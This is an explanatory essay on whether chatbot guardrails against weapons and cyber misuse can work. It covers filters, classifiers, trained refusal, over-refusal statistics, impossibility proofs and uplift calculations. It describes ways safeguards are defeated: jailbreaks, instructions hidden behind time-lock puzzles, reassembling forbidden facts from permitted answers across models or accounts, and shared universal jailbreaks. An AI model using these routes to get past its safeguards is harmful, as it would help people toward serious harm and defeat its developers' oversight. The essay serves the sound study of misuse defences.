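# Can chatbot guardrails keep dangerous information from people who want it?

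## How chatbot guardrails work and what the dispute is about

Guardrails are measures that stop a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini from giving a harmful answer. Some are habits the model learned in training, and others are separate programs the developer adds. They cover many subjects, including hate speech and self-harm, but the dispute is sharpest over those where the harm would be greatest: biological and chemical weapons, explosives, and attacks on computer systems. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute calls these measures "misuse safeguards", a term it also uses for checks that keep some people from using a system at all.

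Critics say that chatbot guardrails are easy to get round, because they react to the wording of a request and a determined user can find other words. They also say that the information is public anyway, so refusing to give it protects nothing. Defenders mostly concede that a determined user may get through, but say that guardrails can still make misuse harder. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, set out what were then its strictest protections in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which gives the aim as making models "harder to use for catastrophic harm".

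A guardrail can let some dangerous information through and still make misuse harder, so critics and defenders may both be right about this. But if a chatbot adds nothing to what a library or search engine already offers, the strength of its guardrails hardly matters. The Decoder's 2026 news report *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* leaves open whether chatbots create new risks by providing fast, tailored knowledge or simply make existing information easier to find.

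### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a bakery's customer chatbot may discuss anything except the recipe for the house carrot cake. The simplest guardrail is a keyword filter, a program that blocks text containing any word or phrase on a fixed list. The bakery's list has one entry, "carrot cake". If a mother asks whether the carrot cake contains nuts, the filter raises a false alarm, blocking a question the bakery wants answered. If a rival baker asks what goes into the orange sponge with the cream-cheese icing, the filter misses the request because it doesn't contain the listed phrase. A longer list would block more requests for the recipe, but also more harmless questions.

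The rival's message now reaches a second layer, a classifier on the input. A classifier is a separate model, or a probe on the chatbot's internal state, that scores requests or answers for harm and can block them. It learns patterns from examples, so it can react to "sponge", "icing" and "what goes into" together even if no single word is suspicious. The operator picks the score at which the system blocks a message. If the rival's message scores 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 blocks it and a threshold of 0.8 lets it pass. Lowering the threshold stops more messages like the rival's but also more like the mother's, though a good classifier separates the two much better than a list can.

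If the message passes, the model itself may decline to answer. This learned habit of declining certain requests is called trained refusal. Developers train this habit into the model by showing it examples of good responses and then rewarding it for producing more like them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse.

If the model starts to answer, a classifier can check the output. Harmful content is easier to detect there than in the input, because even an innocent-sounding question can produce a list of ingredients with weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, which announced the company's 2025 measures, describes classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful content.

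OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, describes a more elaborate system of checks. A fast "topical" classifier decides only whether a conversation touches biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. Anything it flags goes to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which classifies the chatbot's response by type of threat and blocks responses in the high-risk categories. In higher-risk uses, more classifiers monitor the chatbot's internal activity as it writes. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check runs, then either blocks the answer or resumes it.

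The last layer works after the fact, so it cannot take back an answer that a user has already read. Our rival has by now asked nine times in nine ways, a pattern that no single message would reveal. At OpenAI, accounts that cross a risk threshold go to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and the company may then restrict, suspend or ban them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, pays outsiders who report them, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them.

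A second layer helps only if it catches harmful requests that the first one misses. Suppose each layer misses one harmful request in ten. One in a hundred will get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten will if both miss the same ones. This is why OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

False alarms also add up. Two layers that each wrongly block one legitimate request in a hundred will together block up to two in a hundred. Blocking legitimate requests is called over-refusal, and it hurts developers directly. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI executives told staff that models should not say "no" too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. Astra's test results also show the trade-off between stopping harmful requests and allowing legitimate ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation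 that tested the model for OpenAI, found that Astra with its guardrails on refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it ought to refuse, against 66.2 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also let through fewer benign requests, 95.3 per cent against 99 per cent.

### What "keyword-style" describes

Taken literally, the critics' phrase describes only the first layer. In the monitoring system OpenAI describes for Astra, a learned classifier does even the initial sorting. But the phrase has a history, and its broader sense is harder to dismiss.

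OpenAI's early "refusal rules" were a list of topics that ChatGPT would decline to address, according to Herald Business, a Korean newspaper recounting the same Wall Street Journal investigation. A model has to use some judgement to decide whether a request falls under a listed topic, but the topic is a poor guide to danger, since most questions about viruses come from students or people who are ill. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT could lose track of the rules in long conversations.

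The broader charge is that learned layers can behave like a list without containing one. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same technical information, one worded slightly more suspiciously. The model answered one in full and flatly refused the other. A single pair of prompts proves little about how often this happens, but *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, also describes refusal-based safety as often dependent on surface behaviour. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals in cybersecurity block benign defensive work and let malicious requests through when the user hides the intent.

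### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI responded with GPT-5 in August 2025 by changing what the model is trained to decide. Under refusal training, the model complied in full if it judged a request acceptable and declined if it didn't. That works for openly malicious requests but badly for dual-use ones, which could serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one, because the model has to guess the user's motive and its whole response depends on that guess.

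Safe-completion training focuses on the model's answer. The model can answer directly, give a general answer that leaves out operational detail, or refuse, explain why and offer an alternative. The company rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test is now "meaningful facilitation", which means whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step instructions, troubleshooting, sensitive data and generating ideas all count towards it. The model still refuses when a user clearly states a harmful intent, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

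In the reinforcement-learning stage, where the model learns from rewards, the reward for a response is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a response needs both to score well. In an example with invented numbers, a detailed dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so it might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation that stops short of the dangerous detail might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Over many rounds of training, the model becomes more likely to give the third kind of response.

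Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Because the two models also differ in many other ways, the researchers built a second pair that differed only in safety training. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, the new training did not make this pair's answers safer, but it raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale. o3 and GPT-5 Thinking differed more in how harmful their unsafe answers were. A grading model rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers on biology as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's.

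OpenAI tested its own product and mostly used its own models as graders, though outside reviewers who had not seen its policy also judged GPT-5 Thinking the safer of the two production models. The prompts came from ordinary use, so the results are weak evidence of how the method handles someone trying to defeat it. But the results do show that "keyword-style" is a poor description of what OpenAI now trains its models to do, however the models behave in practice.

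### What a chatbot adds

The claim that the information is public anyway needs a measure, and the usual one is uplift: how much better people do at a task with a chatbot than with the other resources open to them, usually the internet. As a difference in the chance of success,

uplift = P(success with internet and chatbot) − P(success with internet alone)

If 10 people in 100 can do something with a search engine alone and 15 in 100 can do it with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is 5 percentage points. A guardrail on the chatbot can remove at most those 5 points, because the first 10 people don't need the chatbot.

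Language models learn their biology from scientific papers, books and online discussions, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), and nobody in the dispute thinks that chatbots hold secret information. The paper argues that they are still a concern because the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and a website cannot help a person who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. This is a reason to expect uplift, but the argument does not measure it.

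It does suggest that the word "information" is too broad. In the bakery example, the rival might learn a single fact, such as that the cake contains walnuts. A working plan would also give the quantities, the order of the steps and the timings, all fitted to the rival's own oven. If the cake then sinks in the middle, the rival needs somebody who can hear what happened and say what to change. Much of what such a person knows is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and is hard to write down.

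The argument that information is public anyway is strongest against guarding facts, and developers largely accept it there. Anthropic says that its 2025 protections do not aim to withhold single pieces of commonly available information, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. They target help with extended, end-to-end work on weapons, but only where that help is "additive to what is already possible without large language models". A plan falls between a single fact and end-to-end help. Its parts may all be public, but someone still has to find them, discard the wrong ones and put the rest in order, which a search engine will not do.

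OpenAI hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. It is therefore less concerned about one response slipping past one layer, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". If the hypothesis is right, a screenshot of one forbidden answer is weaker evidence against guardrails than it looks. The serious threat is then a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests and so keeps working as the questions change. Guardrails would also have to hold up in long conversations, where troubleshooting happens and where the early refusal rules failed.

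### Who is asking

People who ask for dangerous information differ in how much they already know and how long they will keep trying. A curious or impulsive user asks once, out of idle interest or in a moment of distress, and may give up after a single refusal. A motivated novice has a purpose and some patience but little training. A skilled group has training, money and enough people to assign someone specifically to getting past the guardrail.

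Developers' thresholds follow a similar division. Anthropic activated its stricter protections when it could no longer rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop weapons. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry refers to a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and its "Critical" level to an expert pursuing a novel one. OpenAI designed Astra's biological safeguards with the novice in mind and has only begun to prepare for the expert. A skilled group can also avoid the outer layers altogether by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Pretraining data filtering, which removes hazardous documents before training begins, is an attempt to create a guardrail that would remain in such a model after it is downloaded.

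The layers cannot determine which kind of person is typing. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise. A student might ask it for homework, but it could also be one piece of someone's weapons project. The text is the same in both cases, and any reassuring context comes from the user, who may have made it up, so better analysis of the request cannot settle which case it is. Wybitul proposes that the system refuse such ambiguous questions by default and answer them only for people who prove who they are, through an identity check for moderate risks and a biosafety certificate for high ones.

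Developers already offer some trusted access, which means giving vetted users answers that the general public is refused. OpenAI runs such a programme for life-science organisations, and Anthropic manually vets the users it exempts from its classifiers. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has advised both companies, argues in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) for withholding a wider range of biological information and sharing it only with approved users. Wybitul acknowledges that such schemes tie people's names to their questions and may shut out legitimate researchers in countries where the required certificate does not exist.

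## What theory says no filter can do

An operator can retrain a filter, lengthen its list of blocked terms or add a second filter, and each change may reduce the number of mistakes. Since 2023, several groups of computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, this number cannot reach zero. Their proofs concern the worst case and show that any filter of a given kind will either let some harmful text through or block some harmless text. How much the proofs help critics of guardrails depends on the assumptions.

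### Judging what a text means

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish rules about a text's form from rules about its meaning. "Contains no word from this list" is a rule about form, and a keyword filter can enforce it without error. Developers mostly care about rules about meaning, such as "does not explain how to commit tax fraud", and the paper gives two reasons why no program can enforce these perfectly.

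The first concerns computer code, which chatbots write in large amounts. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no general method can decide what a program will do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "cake". Take any program that prints nothing, and add a last line that prints "cake". The checker would reveal whether the original program ever finishes, since the last line runs only if it does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. The same reasoning rules out a perfect checker for malicious code.

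The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not cover real ones. They argue that the difficulty persists in practice, and give virus detection as an example. But people still find antivirus software worth running, so the example also supports using filters.

The second argument works for texts of limited length, so it avoids this objection. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user specifies, and that a coded text is as forbidden as the original if the reader can decode it. If the bakery's chatbot writes "The shop opens at nine," a reader with the right private codebook could decode that sentence into the carrot-cake recipe, and the filter cannot detect which codebook a reader has. The same is true of any other sentence, so an operator who insists on certainty has to block every sentence.

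This argument depends on requiring certainty. A filter that only has to be right nearly all the time can let the sentence through, because hardly anyone has such a codebook. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that 2023 models often made mistakes when following complicated instructions, though they expected added tools to fix this. They did not study guardrails that read a model's internal state, such as the monitors OpenAI now runs on Astra, and the strict version of their second result does not cover systems that examine the request and the answer together.

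### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter has to check every message, so operators want it to use much less computing power than the chatbot. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can make the filter fail. They also argue that the difference is hard to avoid, because if the filter were as powerful as the chatbot, the operator could use the filter as the chatbot and would then need a way to make the filter safe.

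Their main proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. One version uses repeated squaring. Start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33. The answer is 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can take a shortcut:

(3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20

2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20

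2⁴ = 16

When the number is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find its two factors on an ordinary computer. The puzzle's maker chose the factors and can use the shortcut, but everyone else has to do all the squarings one after another. The maker also sets how long the puzzle takes by choosing the number of squarings.

In the proof, a harmful instruction is hidden behind a puzzle inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't. The filter also can't distinguish this prompt from ordinary innocent ones, so it must allow both kinds or block both.

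The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography but unproven. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings. Most importantly, it depends on a model that Ball and colleagues constructed to look for locked instructions and obey them, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be "contrived". They have proved that there are possible models a prompt filter alone cannot protect, but not that ChatGPT or Claude is one of them. Two further versions of the theorem extend the result to more powerful filters, but only by assuming that the model cooperates with the attacker.

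Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. In 2016 thieves took more than 60 million dollars from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that specialists had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason to look for practical versions of the attack, but we can't tell from one theft how many theoretical flaws can be exploited in practice.

Output filters have more information, since they can see the answer. Ball and colleagues prove that these can fail too, even when the filter has more computing power than the model. But their theorem is about answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Step-by-step instructions for a known weapon are probably easier to recognise than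 a discriminatory business plan, so the theorem supports the critics less in the cases that worry people most. It may matter more for new weapon designs, whose dangers even an expert might miss.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot leave a model's judgement to a separate program. This is a reason not to rely on outer filters alone. If anything, it supports using trained refusal and probes on the model's internal state, although the theorem does not guarantee that either works.

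### What an impossibility proof leaves open

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) brought this kind of argument to a general audience. Even if its headline is right, an impossibility proof doesn't distinguish a filter that misses a third of harmful requests from one that misses one in a million. Both have holes, but anyone worried about misuse would much prefer the second.

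The proofs also don't establish how much effort it takes to find a hole. An amateur might find one in five minutes, or it might take a team of specialists five months. Only tests on real systems can show which, and the results may change each time a developer updates the guardrail.

Glukhov and colleagues do not recommend giving up. They want developers to borrow methods, including access controls and user monitoring, from computer security, which they note often deals with problems it cannot solve. They also accept the defenders' main point, that better detection can make an attacker's work harder.

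### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Even if a filter judged every message correctly, someone could still work out forbidden information by combining permitted answers, without a jailbreak. Suppose a company's chatbot may give the average salary of any team but must never reveal what one person earns. It gives the average for a team of four as £40,000. After Priya joins, it gives the average for the five of them as £42,000. The total has risen from £160,000 to £210,000, so Priya earns £50,000.

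A person can assemble forbidden information from permitted parts. This composition problem affects any guardrail that examines each exchange separately, because the harm comes from the combination. But Glukhov and colleagues note that the person has to know how the parts fit together. By this argument, composition helps a skilled group more than a novice.

Later work weakened that reassurance by giving the planning to a second model. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much closer a set of permitted answers brought this second model to a forbidden one:

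leakage = (confidence after) × log(confidence after ÷ confidence before)

Here confidence means the probability that the second model assigns to the correct answer. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 2. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the correct answer's probability is still very low. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, composition leaked 0.95 and a standard jailbreak method leaked 0.43. With a different second model, the figures were 0.59 and 0.28. These were small models from 2024, and a multiple-choice answer contains far less information than a working plan.

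The same paper contains a proof that limiting leakage makes a chatbot less useful. Suppose the chatbot limits leakage by sometimes returning a blank instead of an answer. If one answer could leak at most 0.5 and the operator will tolerate 0.1, the chatbot can answer one time in five. To keep the total within 0.1 over ten questions, assuming the leaks add up, each question may leak only 0.01, so the chatbot can answer one time in fifty. Honest users who ask the same questions get blanks just as often.

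Glukhov and colleagues extend the result to every mechanism that guarantees such a limit. Honest users lose the most when they want to know the same things as the attacker, so a virologist might lose a great deal and a baker almost nothing. An operator can limit the overall loss by protecting only a few subjects.

People can get the parts from different chatbots. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines tasks that combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A capable model will do the first part, and a weak model with poor guardrails can do the second. In a test that asked for computer code with a deliberate security flaw, one such pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while neither model alone exceeded about 3 per cent. Another model graded the results, and developers have long since replaced all the models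 involved. But the argument still applies to newer models, because even a perfect guardrail on one chatbot cannot control what people do with its harmless answers elsewhere.

### The same question from different people

Composition is hard to stop because most people who ask for the parts have good reasons. Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot the same question about viruses, and one of them means harm. A filter that checks only the text must treat them all alike, so it either answers the person who means harm or refuses the other 999 as well.

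This is the context problem. A filter could interpret a question correctly and still be unable to determine whether to allow it, because that depends on who is asking and why. Wybitul argues that trained refusal and separate classifiers share this weakness, since both rely mainly on what the user has written. Ball and colleagues describe a different problem, in which filters fail because they cannot work out what a prompt contains.

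In theory, verifying users helps because it adds information from outside the conversation. The case is strong for questions that a chatbot already refuses, because a legitimate user can still accept the refusal or can go through a check and get an answer, and safety need not suffer if the check is strict enough. For questions that a chatbot currently answers, the check puts a new burden on honest people. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system, requiring verification for everything related to pathogens, would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. But that is an average over all users, and the share could be close to 100 per cent for a virologist.

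Verification is also better at establishing who users are than why they want the information. An identity check costs less than two dollars per user, but a person with a valid passport can still have bad intentions. Wybitul expects such checks to work mainly by deterring people and leaving a record for investigators. Nobody had tested the whole scheme when Wybitul proposed it.

### Watching accounts as well as messages

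Defenders can address the composition problem more directly by monitoring the whole series of questions. If one account asks for the average salary before Priya joined and then for the average after, a monitor that stores the first question can block the second. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that such monitors "show promise" in cases that single-prompt detectors miss.

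But the two questions might come from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that standard monitors do poorly when the evidence is spread across accounts. The paper's monitor groups similar requests from all users as they arrive, and a model checks whether each group looks like parts of one attack. The extra checking caused little delay for most users, though the slowest one per cent of requests took noticeably longer.

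In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that this also has a limit. Suppose two colleagues each ask the salary chatbot one question. The company's records will be identical whether they compare answers over lunch or never speak to each other, so a monitor that relies on those records cannot block colleagues who compare answers without also blocking those who don't.

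How much this matters depends on how well the service can recognise ordinary users. Sun and colleagues calculated what share of legitimate requests for the information attackers wanted an ideal monitor would have to block to stop every attack in their data, if attackers had only one attempt. The share was about 0.8 per cent when legitimate users had stable accounts that the service recognised, and 17.5 per cent when everyone used a new account. Repeated attempts eroded the advantage of stable accounts. None of the practical monitors the researchers tested reliably stopped the attacks while keeping false alarms within their limits of 1 per cent for requests of this kind and 0.5 per cent for unrelated ones.

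These figures are not estimates for any deployed chatbot, because the tasks were synthetic programming exercises and Sun and colleagues built the legitimate requests themselves. They accept that monitoring accounts can work when the service can link an attacker's requests to one another. Where it cannot, they suggest reliable identity checks, making new accounts costly, or controlling what users can do with the answers. Their argument, like Wybitul's, supports verification, but for a different reason. Although an identity check may reveal little about a person's motives, it makes it harder for one person to pass as several.

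## How a barrier that can be crossed may still reduce misuse

The case for a guardrail that determined people can get past depends on how many people are that determined and what happens to the rest.

Getting round a guardrail takes time, because the user has to try different wordings or search for a jailbreak someone else has found. It may also take skill, and it carries some risk, since repeated suspicious requests can get the user's account closed or lead a human to review the conversation. Each of these obstacles makes some people stop. Suppose 1,000 people want help with something dangerous, and half of those who reach each obstacle give up there. After three obstacles, 125 people are left, although the other 875 could have kept trying.

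The real numbers would probably fall more slowly, because the least committed people leave first and those who reach each later obstacle are harder to deter. If the three obstacles stop 50, 20 and 10 per cent of those who reach them, 360 people get to the end. That is still far fewer than 1,000, but it counts only the people who get the chatbot's help. Some of the other 640 will carry on with a search engine, and a few of those may succeed.

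### How much misuse a guardrail removes

Suppose 1,000 people attempt the same harmful project and 1 per cent of them would succeed with the internet alone, which makes 10 successes. If a chatbot multiplies everyone's chance of success by 5, there are 50. If a guardrail blocks 900 of the 1,000 from getting the chatbot's help, those 900 fall back on the internet and produce 9 successes, while the 100 who get through produce 5. The total is 14 instead of 50, a fall of 72 per cent.

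The same steps work for any numbers. Let N be the number of people, p the chance of success with the internet alone, r the factor by which the chatbot multiplies that chance, and b the share of people the guardrail stops from getting the chatbot's help.

successes without the guardrail = N × r × p

successes with the guardrail = (b × N × p) + ((1 − b) × N × r × p)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves b × N × p × (r − 1). Dividing that by the number of successes without the guardrail gives

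share of successes removed = b(1 − 1/r)

Either of the critics' two complaints, if true, makes the product small. If guardrails are easy to get round, b is close to 0. If the information is public anyway, r is close to 1, so 1 − 1/r is close to 0. Even a perfect guardrail, with b = 1, cannot remove more than 1 − 1/r of the successes.

Nobody knows the true value of b, so the 0.9 used here is invented. The r values 1.42 and 2.62 come from trials with human participants, which a later section covers, and r = 5 is hypothetical. With b = 0.9, meaning that nine people in ten fail to pass the guardrail, it would remove about 27 per cent of successes if r is 1.42, 56 per cent if r is 2.62 and 72 per cent if r is 5, so its effect depends on how useful the chatbot was to begin with.

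The formula leaves out some effects that would make guardrails look better. Some people who fail to get the chatbot's help may drop the project or waste weeks on failed jailbreaks, but the formula assumes that they all carry on with the same chance of success. It also assumes that a jailbreak gives full access to what the chatbot knows. In the tests described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), answers obtained through jailbreaks usually had less detail than an unguarded model's, though partly because testers moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass. If the chances of the 100 people who get through were tripled instead of multiplied by 5, the total in the example would fall from 14 successes to 12.

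A guardrail prevents less misuse when people can turn to other chatbots. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that guardrails vary greatly by company and by subject, and that some take little time or money to defeat. A person whom one chatbot refuses could therefore try another, so b should count only the people who can't get similar help from any chatbot. One company's excellent guardrail may add very little to b if a rival sells an equally capable model with a poor guardrail.

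### When the most capable people get through

The calculation so far treats all 1,000 people as equally able, but they probably aren't. Someone who can defeat a guardrail probably has more technical skill, patience or money than someone who can't, and these also help with the rest of the project.

Suppose there are again 50 successes without a guardrail, but the 900 people it would stop account for only 10 of them. The other 40 come from the 100 people who can get through. If r is 5, taking the chatbot away from the 900 cuts their successes from 10 to 2 and the total from 50 to 42. The guardrail still stops nine people in ten, but it removes 16 per cent of the successes instead of 72 per cent. If r is 1.42, it removes about 6 per cent instead of 27. In the formula, b must be the stopped people's share of the *successes* without a guardrail, which is 0.2 here, not their share of the population.

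This reduction from 50 successes to 42 might still be most of what a guardrail could achieve. If the 100 skilled people would have had their 40 successes without any chatbot, the chatbot added only 8 successes, all among the novices, and the guardrail removed all of them. If the chatbot multiplied the skilled people's chances by 5 as well, it added 40 successes, and the guardrail removed a fifth of them. The share of added misuse that a guardrail prevents therefore depends on whether chatbots also help experts or mainly help beginners.

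Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many people with few resources or the few with many pose the greater biological risk. In their mathematical model, an attacker has to pass a series of independent steps, and more powerful actors have a better chance at each one. A few actors have a great deal of power and most have little. The likely perpetrator of an attack is a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

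A cruder version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 100 weak actors for every strong one, and that a weak actor passes each step half the time while a strong one passes nine times in ten. A weak actor then completes a ten-step project about once in a thousand tries and a strong one about once in three, so strong actors account for roughly 78 per cent of successes. If the project has only five steps, weak actors account for about 84 per cent.

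If a chatbot in effect removes steps for beginners, it increases the danger from the people a guardrail is best at stopping. If it leaves the long series of steps in place, most of the danger comes from people a guardrail probably won't stop. Sandberg and Nelson's result therefore gives some support to both sides, and it depends on hard-to-check assumptions about how power is distributed.

### How a developer could argue that a chatbot is safe enough

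A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot needs evidence as well as a formula with an invented value for b, and can organise that evidence into a "safety case". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which is roughly a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The easiest safety case for a chatbot is that it isn't capable of giving dangerous help. Once it is capable, the developer has to argue that guardrails keep the risk low enough.

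Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out such an argument for a hypothetical developer. It concerns novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a project as an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

The developer begins with red-teaming. Experts write harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask, and the developer pays skilled testers to get answers to them. The results are plotted as a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got answered over time. Testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks, so the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds the time it would take to get a new account. A second group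 of testers estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

The other inputs come from experts and from tests of what the model can do. They are the number of attempts a year, the damage that one success would cause, how long people are willing to keep going, and their chance of success after a given amount of time, both with no chatbot and with an unguarded one. The basic calculation is

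risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

where the average depends on how long people persist. The developer works this out for a world without the chatbot and again for a world with the guarded chatbot. The difference is the risk that releasing it would add.

Clymer and colleagues treat the guardrail purely as a delay. They assume a user makes the same requests in the same order as with an unguarded chatbot and benefits just as much from the answers, but takes longer to get them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt a project and that anyone who finishes the work has a one-in-ten chance of success. The work takes 100 days with the internet alone and 30 days with an unguarded chatbot. Getting past the guardrail adds 40 days, so the work takes 70 days with a guarded one.

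| | Days of work | People who would last that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Unguarded chatbot | 30 | 40 | 4 |
| Guarded chatbot | 70 | 10 | 1 |

The unguarded chatbot adds 3.5 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.5. The developer multiplies the 0.5 by the damage per success and compares the result with a limit chosen in advance.

Before a result below the limit can justify releasing the chatbot, the developer has to defend several claims. Helping novices with this kind of project must be the only way the chatbot could add serious risk. The testers must be better than novices at getting past guardrails, so that the test, if anything, underestimates the delay. The developer must notice when the risk is rising and correct it within a month, a period that Clymer and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It must also keep the guardrails running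 for as long as people can use the chatbot. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which accompanied the paper, notes that after release new ways of getting past guardrails will emerge and more people will try them, so the developer has to keep revisiting the argument.

The weakest part of the calculation is probably the estimate of how long people will persist. Testers can roughly measure the 40-day delay, but no test measures how many would-be attackers would put up with it. If 20 people rather than 10 would last 70 days, the guarded chatbot adds 1.5 successes a year, three times the earlier estimate, with no change to the guardrail. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false. They suggest that developers compensate by choosing cautious values, but warn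 that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

Anthropic did not try to quantify the risk of misuse when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safeguards report says that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". The company instead aimed to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. This approach also assumes that making misuse harder reduces it, but doesn't estimate by how much. It avoids false precision, but leaves outsiders with no figure to check and no agreed point at which the obstacles would be too small.

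### One jailbreak, many users

Clymer and colleagues' calculation treats each attempt as independent, so one person's progress doesn't affect anyone else's. A shared jailbreak undermines this assumption and much of the case for making misuse take more effort. If one person spends 100 hours finding a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the work averages six minutes per user, and the later users don't need the finder's skill.

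*Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) describes the general problem in computer security of a "class break", which defeats every system of a certain kind at once. A burglar needs skill and time to pick a mechanical lock, and has to start again at the next door. An electronic hotel lock may have a design flaw that lets an attacker make a key card for every door. If the attacker publishes the software, people with no skill can open the doors too. Schneier compares burglaries, which happen to a few houses a year, with floods, which happen to the whole neighbourhood or to nobody.

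By the same reasoning, a guardrail's average performance can be misleading. A guardrail might keep out nine people in ten for eleven months, then only one in ten in the twelfth because somebody has posted a jailbreak online. With r at 5, the share of successes it removes would drop from 72 per cent to 8 per cent until the developer blocked the jailbreak.

The damage done in the meantime depends largely on how quickly the developer can respond. Anthropic regards publicly available universal jailbreaks as the most important threat. Its safeguards report says that adjusting the classifiers to stop one can often take between one and ten days. Fixing more fundamental weaknesses may take weeks or months. In one method Anthropic describes, a language model writes many variations on a known jailbreak, and the company trains a classifier to block them. Anthropic found that this worked well against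 similar jailbreaks but less well against different ones.

Developers can fix only the jailbreaks they know about, which is one reason to pay people to report them. Anthropic's rewards in 2025 had a maximum of 26,000 dollars, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also accepts reports of jailbreaks that are already public. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

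Fixing jailbreaks matters because the projects that worry developers most are slow. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If someone needs help for 90 days and each public jailbreak works for 10 days, that person has to find nine in a row, and may lose an account each time the developer reviews its records. When a jailbreak is shared, more people can use it with little effort, but the developer can also find it more easily.

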